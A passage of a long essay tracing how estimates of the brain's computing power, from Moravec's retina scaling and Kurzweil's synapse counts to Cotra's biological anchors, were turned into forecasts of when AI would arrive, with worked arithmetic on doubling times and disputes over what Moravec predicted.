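# From Moravec and Kurzweil to biological anchors: how estimates of the brain's computing power became AI forecasts

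## The basic argument, and what would count as inheriting it

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence start from an estimate of how much computing the human brain does. The forecaster then uses the rate at which computers are getting cheaper to work out when a machine of that power will be affordable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, began making such estimates in the early 1970s, by his own account in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil later brought the method to a much larger audience. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), produced a long forecast that also relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Readers have argued ever since over whether Cotra's forecast is the old argument with better calculations or a different argument that also uses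 such an estimate.

### Operations, neurons and prices

The usual measure of computing power in this literature is floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that the computer holds in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP/s measures a speed. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a year does about 3 × 10²² FLOP. Moravec used an older unit, MIPS, which stands for millions of instructions per second and converts only roughly to FLOP/s. Both units leave out memory and the speed at which a machine moves data. Cotra's brain figures come from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which assumed that a computer would have enough of both.

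Because the quantities are huge and very uncertain, forecasters work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The number 10¹⁵ is a one followed by fifteen zeros, and 10¹⁷ is two orders of magnitude larger, or a hundred times as much.

The brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in signalling. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down its output fibre to its junctions with other cells, called synapses. There the spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect varies from synapse to synapse and changes with past activity. Modellers often represent it with a single number, a weight, which suggests counting each spike arriving at a synapse as one operation, or a few. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing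 rate and the operations per signal gives an estimate by what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method. The functional method starts from a piece of the brain whose job a machine can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computing the machine needs for that job to the whole brain. Both methods involve a good deal of guesswork, since neuroscientists do not know what task most of the brain's circuits perform.

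Prices are easier to measure. Forecasters usually express their fall as a doubling time, the number of years it takes for the same money to buy twice the computing. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) put it at two years in the decades after the Second World War, 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Recent progress has been slower than Moravec's 12 months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that the performance per dollar of AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 improved by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. Progress was uneven, with almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then a rapid jump as a new generation of chips arrived. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* still gave the 49% figure in November 2026. The doubling time also depends on which chips are counted. In an older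 analysis of graphics processors, the chips on which most AI runs, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.07 years for the models that machine-learning researchers typically used and 2.95 years for the fastest ones on the market.

### The three steps

Moravec's 1998 paper has the argument in nearly its barest form:

1. Estimate the operations per second that would suffice to do what a human brain does.
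2. Extend the historical trend in computing per dollar into the future.
3. Read off the year when a machine of that power falls to a price that someone will pay.

Here is the sum with invented numbers. Suppose the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, each receives ten signals a second, and each signal is worth one operation. That makes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Suppose $1,000 buys 10¹² FLOP/s today and the doubling time is two years. The machine has to become a thousand times more powerful for the same money. A thousand is very nearly ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and ten doublings take 20 years. In general:

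years to wait = doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ what the budget buys today)

Now let the brain estimate be wrong by a factor of ten. Ten is about 3.3 doublings, so at a two-year doubling time the date moves by 6.6 years. A brain that needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s pushes the crossing from year 20 to nearly year 27, and one that needs 10¹⁴ brings it forward to about year 13. The same error costs more when prices fall slowly:

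| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Years per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Moravec, late 1990s | 3.3 |
| 1.5 years | Moravec, 1980s | 5.0 |
| 1.7 years | Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 5.6 |
| 2 years | Moravec, after the war | 6.6 |
| 2.95 years | Epoch AI, fastest graphics chips | 9.8 |

This is why people who know their brain estimates are crude have still been willing to attach dates to them. An error that would ruin most calculations moves the date by only a few years. Some disagreements about the brain therefore matter much more to the forecast than others. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the number of neurons in the brain is uncertain, with estimates running from 61 to 99 billion. At a two-year doubling time, that range changes the date by less than 18 months. Carlsmith found that earlier estimates based on counting synapses ran from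 about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second (not always the same kind of operation), and those five orders of magnitude change the date by 33 years.

Mistakes about the price trend have a different effect, because the wait is proportional to the doubling time. If the doubling time is three years instead of two, the wait in the invented example grows from 20 years to 30, a bigger change than a tenfold error about the brain would cause.

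The forecast date also depends on the budget. In the example, a buyer with $1 million instead of $1,000 can have 10¹⁵ FLOP/s today. Moravec estimated that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of the brain, but he thought nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person when people were so plentiful. He therefore based his date for human-like machines on the $1,000 computer, and got the 2020s.

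Moravec did a version of this calculation himself in reply to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether progress would speed up if someone fired most AI researchers and gave their computers to the rest. Moravec's toy model assumed a workstation of 100 MIPS, a requirement of 100 million MIPS, and a cost of computing that halves every year. The gap is a factor of a million, or about 20 doublings, so full AI arrives in year 20. If the same money were concentrated on ten researchers with a supercomputer each, the hardware would be ready in year 14, although Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then.

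### Software, and the cost of training

That doubt points to software, which the three steps leave out. They give a date for hardware, but a fast computer can't think without suitable software. Forecasting AI from the hardware date therefore requires assuming that the software will arrive at about the same time. Moravec and Kurzweil both recognized this and argued for the assumption separately. Moravec argued that "computer power is the pacing factor for AI", meaning that growth in computing power sets the speed of progress. He allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly received vastly more computing power than they were used to.

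Machine learning makes it possible to measure the software problem by the computing needed to solve it. A programmer who cannot write down the steps for telling a dog from a cat can instead show a neural network many labelled pictures, and adjust its internal weights after each one so that it does better on similar pictures later. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes this process, called training, as a brute-force alternative to programming that works without explicit instructions but needs many examples and hence a lot of computing. Using the finished system takes far less computing. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP on one picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

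There are two quantities to forecast. Run-time compute is the speed, in FLOP/s, that a finished system needs to run. Training compute is the total work, in FLOP, needed to produce it. The three-step argument concerns run-time compute, though Moravec did distinguish the two in 1998. He imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot sold. But he treated this as a saving that would let robots "do more with less", and the date he forecast was still when sufficiently powerful computers would become cheap.

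Cotra's forecast, known as "biological anchors", tried to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cotra used quantities from biology to guess how much computing the training would take. Cotra released the forecast in September 2020 with a post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), inviting comments and warning that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". According to Epoch AI's summary, the forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, a median that Cotra rounded to 2050.

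### Evidence of descent

Two forecasts can look alike because one author borrowed from the other or because both reached the same argument independently. Here the second explanation is a serious possibility, so a shared outline is poor evidence of borrowing. Anyone who believes that the brain is some sort of computer and has seen a chart of falling computer prices is already close to making the three-step argument.

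Citation is better evidence of inheritance. Carlsmith cites Moravec and Kurzweil by name and calls their analyses "classic", which shows that he knew their work but not that he relied on it, since people also cite work they mean to improve on or reject. In the same passage he writes that brain estimates "play a different role" in Cotra's investigation than they did in those older forecasts.

Reusing the same inputs can also be evidence of descent, if the inputs are unusual enough. Scholars who reconstruct the family trees of manuscripts apply a similar rule. The reference entry *Common errors method* explains that two copies that agree only in preserving the original wording need not be close relatives, because their common ancestor already had that wording. A companion entry, *Error, indicative or significant*, adds that a shared mistake is evidence of kinship only if two scribes would be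 unlikely to make it independently. The figure of 100 billion neurons fails that test. According to Goriely, it became established in the literature around 1991 without a clear source and remained the accepted value until 2009, so two forecasters could both have used it without reading each other. Moravec's multiplier is much stronger evidence. He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina and scaled up his computing estimate by that ratio. Someone who used the same ratio for the same purpose probably got it from him, whether or not it was right.

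The remaining kind of evidence is personal connections. Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg both commented on Moravec's paper in 1998, and Carlsmith thanks both among the experts he consulted for his 2020 report. This links the two works but doesn't show which ideas passed between them. Sandberg, for one, had told Moravec that the retina was a very uncertain guide to the rest of the brain, and his own rough count was a hundred times higher. In March 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom circulated the abstract of Moravec's paper in an email, *ANNOUNCEMENT* (1998). *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) goes through much the same steps as Moravec's paper: the brain's processing power, the date when hardware will match it, and ways of creating the software. But it carries a 1997 copyright and a revision date of October 1998, so the email doesn't establish which way of putting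 the argument came first, and one has to look at what Bostrom cites to find out.

### Defended, stated, unmentioned

We can know that an assumption passed from one author to another without knowing how carefully anyone examined it. Some assumptions come with a defence. Moravec expected computer prices to keep falling, although some engineers thought chip progress was nearly over. He replied that their predecessors had given the same warning in the mid-1970s, that progress had then sped up, and that laboratories had new kinds of device in development. A critic who finds this unconvincing at least has stated reasons to dispute.

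Authors state other assumptions without defending them. Carlsmith, for example, assumes that sufficiently powerful computers could in principle perform the cognitive tasks that the brain performs. He says that this view is widely shared, points to several people who reject it, and adds, "I won't defend it here." That is a reasonable way to keep a long report from getting longer, but it means that later writers shouldn't count his report as support for the assumption.

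The hardest cases are unstated assumptions. Hanson found one in 1998 in Moravec's paper, which tied progress in AI to the hardware available to researchers. Hanson asked which researchers, since the typical computer in the field and the best one might differ enormously. Moravec addressed this only when asked. An author may leave an assumption unstated because they missed it, thought it too obvious to mention, or wrote before anyone had reason to raise it. A forecaster in 1974 who left out the cost of training a brain-sized neural network was not dodging the question, but by 2020 that cost was the main question, and leaving it out would have been a different kind of omission.

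## Moravec, 1974 to 1998: scaling up from the retina

In the early 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford, trying to get a computer to judge distances from pairs of camera images. His computer, a PDP-10, ran about a million instructions per second, which was far too slow. This kind of vision is a small part of what a brain does, so a machine that could do everything a brain does had to be much further off, and he wanted to know how far. In 2004 Moravec listed his three successive estimates of the computing power needed, each ten times the last: 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s, 10¹³ in his 1988 book and 10¹⁴ in 1998.

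### Counting switches

The first answer came from comparing how much switching goes on in a brain and in a computer. Moravec gave the working in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He started from the idea that a thing computes only to the extent that nobody can predict what it will do next, so a rock does no computing at all. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely states in a time t, then

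compute power = log₂ N ÷ t

in bits per second. Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and each able to change once a millisecond. That makes N equal to 2 raised to the power of 40 billion, and the compute power 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. By the same measure the PDP-10 managed about 8.5 million. The brain comes out nearly five million times as powerful, which Moravec called "about a million", and a million machines doing a million instructions a second make 10¹². The count is a generous one, since it credits the brain with every switch its neurons could make, useful or not.

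Moravec's 1976 essay already bases an estimate on vision, though in 2004 he recalled first doing so in the mid-1980s. He reasoned that the optic nerve has a million fibres, the eye handles ten images a second, and the visual cortex is a thousand times as deep as the neurons that carry out one simple operation, such as finding edges. The visual system therefore performs 10,000 operations on a million-point image every second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds to do one, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec cut this factor to 100,000 because a program might not need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) he added that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, which again made the whole brain equivalent to a million PDP-10s. He took the agreement as support, although he had rounded one figure down by a factor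 of five and discounted the other by a factor of sixteen.

### From the retina to the whole brain

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec still measured computers by how unpredictable their instructions were, but he based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina alone. Biologists understood the retina better than any other large part of the nervous system, and robot vision programs did some of the same work. He estimated that the retina's work took a billion operations per second, then scaled this up by neuron count to ten trillion for the whole brain.

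Carlsmith's 2020 report gives the 1988 figure as 10¹⁴, which is wrong. The book has "10 teraops", or 10¹³, and *The Universal Robot*, an essay that Moravec wrote in 1991, uses the same billion operations for the retina and cites the book for ten trillion. The figure of 10¹⁴ belongs to 1998, when Moravec set out the calculation in both his paper and *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), an extract from his next book:

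1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each reporting edges or motion in one patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10 million detections a second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Matching the brain therefore takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

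Moravec's estimate of the computing needed to match the retina is the same as in 1988. His estimate for the brain rose only because he now scaled up from the retina by volume. Neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, so he thought that counting cells underestimated their computing power. When Sandberg questioned this in the 1998 commentaries, Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two half its size, using the same material and energy. He expected evolution to get as much computing as possible out of each unit of volume, however many cells that took.

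Scaling by neurons would have given a much lower estimate of a million MIPS, a hundredth of Moravec's figure, because the 1998 paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Sandberg favoured the neuron ratio and put it at 1,000 to 10,000. This multiplier is smaller than the one Moravec used, so it implies that Moravec's estimate was too large, but Sandberg concluded that the estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. Moravec's reply did not mention the error.

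Sandberg's other objection implied a higher estimate. He pictured the cortex as 10⁸ columns of about 100 neurons, each column connected to about 1% of the others. That makes 10¹⁴ links, which at 100 spikes a second and one instruction per spike require 10¹⁰ MIPS. Moravec replied that counting switching events was a poor way to measure computing: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." The same criticism applies to his own 1976 figure.

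The functional method has an advantage here because it needs no theory of the neuron. Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that protein structures inside neurons also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec could reply that whatever happens inside the retina's cells, its output is a million detections ten times a second, and 1,000 MIPS can match that. But the method assumes that the retina is typical of the brain, and Moravec admitted that it isn't. The retina is thin and important, so evolution may have packed unusually dense computing into it, which would make his brain figure too high. Or the need to stay transparent may have limited its computing, which would make the figure too low. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) he called the scaling "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

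The figure is also not an estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain. It works out to 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate one. He assumed very efficient programs that would each do the job of an assembly of about a thousand neurons.

### Chess and memory

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. The first was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so at chess Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov, though hardly anyone else, could use his brain for chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth,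 and he counted the match as support for the estimate.

The chess comparison is weak support for Moravec's brain estimate, because nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the estimate had been ten times lower, the same reasoning would have required an efficiency of one third instead of one thirtieth, and it is hard to see what would have ruled that out. Moravec put human ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, less than one part in 10¹⁴ of his estimate for the brain. If people can be that inefficient at arithmetic, one thirtieth is one of many possible values for chess.

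The second check used memory. Moravec supposed that each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, which makes 100 million megabytes. With his processing estimate of 100 million MIPS, that gives the brain one megabyte per MIPS, about the ratio computers had kept throughout their history. Unlike the chess comparison, this check uses the synapse count, which played no part in the retina calculation. Sandberg thought one byte per synapse was about right from experience with models. Moravec explained the shared ratio by arguing that a machine with one megabyte per MIPS takes about a second to run through its memory, which suits anything that deals with people. He listed exceptions in both directions, from video processors to time-lapse security cameras.

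### The shrinking budget

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold between 1974 and 1998, from 10¹² to 10¹⁴, but his forecast dates moved mainly because he kept lowering the amount he expected anyone to spend. In 1974 he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, in which a few billion dollars would buy a million linked single-chip computers in about ten years. By the end of the decade he saw that no such project was coming, and thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could build the machine in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he thought even a supercomputer devoted to AI was unlikely. Cutting the budget more than a millionfold, from a few billion dollars to the $1,000 price of a personal computer, requires at least 20 doublings of computing per dollar, while the rise in the brain estimate requires fewer than seven.

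Moravec was also optimistic about prices in the 1976 essay. The cost of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years, and he expected a boom in consumer electronics to bring a hundredfold drop in the next five years and the usual tenfold drop in the five after that. By his estimate, a million dollars would buy human-equivalent computing power in ten years. Two years later, in *The Endless Frontier*, he expected a human-equivalent machine for $10 million by the start of the 21st century.

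In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10 teraops before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. This ten-thousandfold drop in price over 20 years matches the old rate of a factor of ten every five years. He later recalled the forecast as a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, which is nearly the same, since at that rate a $10,000 machine would arrive five years before a $1,000 one.

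Moravec's 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power was ten times higher than his earlier one, which on its own would have pushed his forecast back. But new price data from the 1990s showed computing getting cheaper faster than before, and the two revisions roughly cancelled out. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

### The quarrel with McCarthy

Moravec's adviser at Stanford was John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. According to Moravec's 2004 account, McCarthy thought that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

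McCarthy's notes on the 1976 essay, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), support Moravec's recollection. McCarthy thought that the computers of the time, programmed well enough, could reach human-level intelligence "and perhaps human-level vision". He also doubted that current ideas would be adequate even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than the millionfold increase Moravec was asking for. But Moravec left out McCarthy's concession that the shortest path to AI "may well include" that millionfold increase.

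McCarthy's best objection was that, on Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 could do everything the human visual system does to a single image in about 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. A newer model, the KL-10, could do it in 32,000 seconds, about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time on his research. If raw power was all that was missing, he could have demonstrated human-level vision by letting the machine run overnight. McCarthy also called Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions existed for most AI problems "simply false", but Moravec kept the statement in the 1978 version of the essay.

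That version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), contains a fair reply to the overnight argument, whether or not Moravec meant it as one. He was writing a program to steer a vehicle around obstacles by camera. It took several minutes per image, and he often had to process tens of images to see whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have needed 10 or 100 times as much computing, turning runs of hours into days or weeks, so it wasn't practical to try them. A slow computer can run a finished program, but someone has to find the program first, and a slow computer makes that much harder. This claim is weaker than saying the solutions are known and only the computing power is lacking, but it holds up better against McCarthy's arithmetic.

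Moravec never accepted that existing hardware was sufficient. In his 2000 article *ripples and puddles*, he allowed that this view could seem plausible for reasoning, "but it is preposterous for sensing". He thought computers' success at arithmetic had misled people. Humans are so bad at arithmetic that the first computers replaced thousands of clerks and looked enormously powerful. The same machines were feeble at seeing, which animals have been perfecting for hundreds of millions of years.

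### Does progress follow computer power?

Moravec's historical case for his "pacing factor" rests on the years from 1960 to 1990. Computing per dollar rose enormously in that period, but AI researchers' machines became no more powerful, because the money spent on each one fell just as fast. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) traces the decline from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, all providing about 1 MIPS. After 1990, prices stopped falling and the power of each machine doubled every year. Programs then began to read text and recognize speech, and robots drove across the country.

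Hanson objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech recognition because those fields seemed limited by computing power. They had instead chosen fields they thought were limited by knowledge, meaning how much a program had to be told about the world. It would be unsurprising if progress in the first group followed hardware, and that progress tells us little about the second.

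Moravec replied that the second group had made a "giant mistake" in trying to build intelligence from conscious thought alone. He said that most thought is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up acquiring that knowledge. Moravec did not fully answer. He expected a commercial robot industry to do the necessary experiments and gather the data. He also argued that the amount of trial and error must be manageable, because evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments" and engineers had already covered much of the same ground.

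Hanson had also asked about the Connection Machine, a parallel supercomputer that some AI laboratories owned before 1990. Moravec had tried one with 4,096 processors in 1992, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it for his robot program, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk. This rules out the most obvious counterexample to the 30-year freeze, but it doesn't bear on the question of knowledge.

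In his last message, Hanson asked for a model that would give the rate of successful trials for a given number of researchers and a given amount of computing. He noted that if adding researchers never reduced what each could contribute, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Moravec had already said that ten researchers could not do enough trial and error, however fast their computers. So Moravec believed that AI needed human effort over time as well as computing power, and he assumed that this effort would keep up with the hardware.

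Włodzisław Duch, a physicist who worked on neural networks, made the objection more bluntly. He said that AI needed the right structure as well as speed, and pointed to Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised enormous numbers of logical inferences per second but achieved little. Moravec responded by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a human's, while he estimated that the computers available to AI had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. This is a good argument against McCarthy's position, but Duch had agreed that speed was necessary, and the comparison doesn't show that it is sufficient.

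### What did Moravec predict?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an attack on forecasts of this kind. The essay opens with an imaginary Moravec announcing in 1988 that his new book projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern disputed this.

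They had the stronger argument about the book. The 2010 date comes from the sentence about the $10 million supercomputer, which is about hardware. The same sentence gives 2030 for the personal computer, and the section's title, "Human equivalence in 40 years", points to 2028. A few pages later, Moravec describes a robot that will work alongside people in half a century, reasoning far better than they do and probably perceiving and moving about as well. Amol Mali, a reader who wrote notes on the book in 1995, took it to predict humanlike robots by 2038, and the publisher's description of the 1990 paperback also gives fifty years.

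Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated the argument between 1988 and 1998, but the later dates are already in the 1988 book. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was describing what Moravec should have believed. On that view, if computing power is the bottleneck, AI should arrive with the first machine that has enough of it. Moravec instead thought progress depended on the computers that ordinary researchers could afford, and in 1998 he said that nobody would tie up a supercomputer to imitate one person.

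Moravec repeatedly forecast dates for intelligent machines as well as for hardware. His book *Robot* (1999), according to its publisher's description, predicts human-level machines by 2040 and superior ones by 2050.

| Text | Hardware equal to a brain | Machines equal to people |
|---|---|---|
| *Today's Computers*, 1978 | Within 10 years, for about $1 million | Within 10 years, if software keeps pace |
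| *The Endless Frontier*, 1978 | By the 21st century, for $10 million | 2010 |
| *Mind Children*, 1988 | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | Within about 50 years |
| Moravec's paper, 1998 | In the 2020s, for $1,000 | Within about 50 years |
| *Robot*, 1999 | By about 2030, for $1,000 | 2040 |

In Moravec's forecasts from 1988 on, the machines generally come a decade or two after the $1,000 computer. He did not always keep the two dates separate. In 1998 he told a commentator that he was happy to go on "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020", and in his 2004 account he promised to trace his expectations for human-level robot intelligence but gave mostly dates for hardware.

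Moravec predicted intelligent machines by 2010 in *The Endless Frontier*, ten years before *Mind Children*, without using a brain-compute estimate. He observed that evolution had taken about 300 million years to get from the first neuron to the worm, about 300 million more to reach primitive vertebrates, and another 300 million to reach humans. Technology seemed to be covering the same stages at 30-year intervals, with electronic switching by 1920, electronic computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so he expected the next stage in 2010.

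## Kurzweil and the synapse counters, 1989 to 2008

Moravec thought counting the brain's signals was a poor way to measure its computing power. Other forecasters counted them anyway, because the mechanistic method (synapses times firing rate times operations per signal) needs no robot vision programs and no theory of what the brain is doing. Neuroscientists could supply rough values for the number of synapses and the firing rate, but nobody had a value for the operations per signal, and most authors counted each signal as one operation.

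### Five versions of one sum

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from 10¹⁵ synapses, each handling about ten impulses a second. Robert Freitas, who writes on nanotechnology, used the same rate in 1996 but only 10¹³ synapses. Bostrom gave each of 100 billion neurons 5,000 synapses carrying 100 signals a second, and supposed that each signal contains "say, 5 bits". Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) has the best-known version:

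10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations a second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second

In 2005 Kurzweil used the same synapse count and rate to estimate the computing power needed to copy a particular person, and got a much larger figure.

| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Freitas, 1996 | 10¹³ | 10 | 1 (a bit) | 10¹⁴ |
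| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 (bits) | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, to copy a person | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | 10¹⁹ |

Even without the last row, the results span a factor of a thousand. Most of the disagreement comes from the synapse counts, which differ by a factor of 100, and the firing rates, which differ by a factor of 20. Merkle's and Kurzweil's results are within a factor of two of each other, but they don't confirm each other, because Merkle assumed ten times as many synapses and a twentieth of the rate. Bostrom's inputs multiply to 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded down. The product is a quantity of information in bits, which he relabelled as operations, although a computer might need more or fewer than five operations to handle five bits.

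The high firing rates are the most doubtful inputs. Kurzweil explained in 2005 that a neuron takes five milliseconds to reset, so 200 signals a second is its maximum rate, not its average. Moravec's 1976 count had the same flaw. Bostrom called his 100 signals a second an average, but admitted in a note that his inputs were probably too high.

Merkle had a way to test such rates against the brain's energy supply. He assumed that the brain has 10 watts for useful computation. A spike travels down an insulated nerve fibre by jumping between gaps in the insulation about a millimetre apart, and each jump uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules to discharge the membrane. Ten watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10¹⁵ jumps a second. Merkle noted that a person can recognise an image in a tenth of a second, long enough for a signal to cross about 100 synapses while travelling about 100 millimetres. That is about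 one synapse per jump, so roughly the same limit applies to synapse operations. By this calculation, Kurzweil's estimate requires ten times as many signals as the brain has the energy to send, and Bostrom's requires 25 times as many.

The conversion is the weak step because it counts only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another. A single fibre also has junctions with many other cells along its length, so the true limit could be much higher. Later estimates used lower firing rates, and Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy used averages of about 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Merkle settled on a wide range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, partly because his calculation from the retina gave 10¹² to 10¹⁴.

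### A figure that outlived its argument

Kurzweil had already estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ connection calculations a second seven years before the book. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, a column for *Library Journal*, Kurzweil (1992) compared this figure with the speed of the Ricoh RN100, a computer built to imitate neural networks. The RN100 performed 128 million connection calculations a second, about 150 million times fewer. Kurzweil reasoned that chips double in both speed and number of components every 18 months, so a machine whose parts all work at once should quadruple in power in that time. At that rate the gap would close in about 20 years, and he forecast a personal machine with the brain's capacity in 2012. If power only doubled every 18 months, closing the gap would take 41 years, until 2033.

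By the end of the decade, Kurzweil expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a $1,000 computer to do so around 2020. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he kept the brain estimate, which he called "conservatively high", and repeated the 2020 date. But his equations in the same essay give a date of around 2023 for the $1,000 computer.

In his 2005 book he switched to the functional method. He cited Moravec's retina estimate of 10¹⁴ and added two more:

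- Lloyd Watts, who built working models of the human auditory system, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10¹¹ calculations a second. The brain regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain needs about 10¹⁴.
- A simulation at the University of Texas used 10⁸ calculations a second to reproduce what 10,000 neurons do in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. That is 10,000 for each neuron, or 10¹⁵ for 100 billion of them.

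Kurzweil took the agreement between these estimates as support for the method. They agreed partly because he scaled up the retina estimate by weight and the other two by number of neurons. Scaling the retina estimate by neurons as well would have given about 10¹², and the three estimates would have spanned a factor of a thousand.

He used 10¹⁶ for the rest of the book, as a more cautious figure than any of the three estimates. Nearly the same number had been used since 1992, but it began as a count of synaptic events, and by 2005 it was based on functional estimates with a safety margin added.

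Kurzweil returned to counting synapses to estimate the computing power needed to copy a person. Engineers who only need to match what a brain region does can look for a method that takes less computation, just as an artificial pancreas can release insulin without imitating each cell. Copying someone's memories and personality may not allow such shortcuts, because what makes that person unique could lie in the details of individual neurons. Kurzweil therefore allowed 1,000 calculations for each of about 10¹⁶ synaptic events a second, to capture the complicated ways in which a neuron's branches combine their inputs. He treated the result, 10¹⁹ calculations a second, as an upper bound.

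In 2005, Kurzweil used price charts to project that a personal computer would perform 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2025. He moved the date up to about 2020 by assuming that people would use chips designed for one repetitive job or borrow idle computers over the internet. He expected the software to take about another decade. He also projected that by 2050, $1,000 would buy more processing power than all human brains combined.

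### Prices that fall faster and faster

Moravec had noticed in the 1990s that computing was getting cheaper at an increasing rate, and Kurzweil turned this into a law. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers, and found that it had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He argued that whenever one technology can't be improved further, another replaces it, as transistors had replaced vacuum tubes. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to come next.

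The curve he fitted to the data was

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900) ÷ 100) − 11

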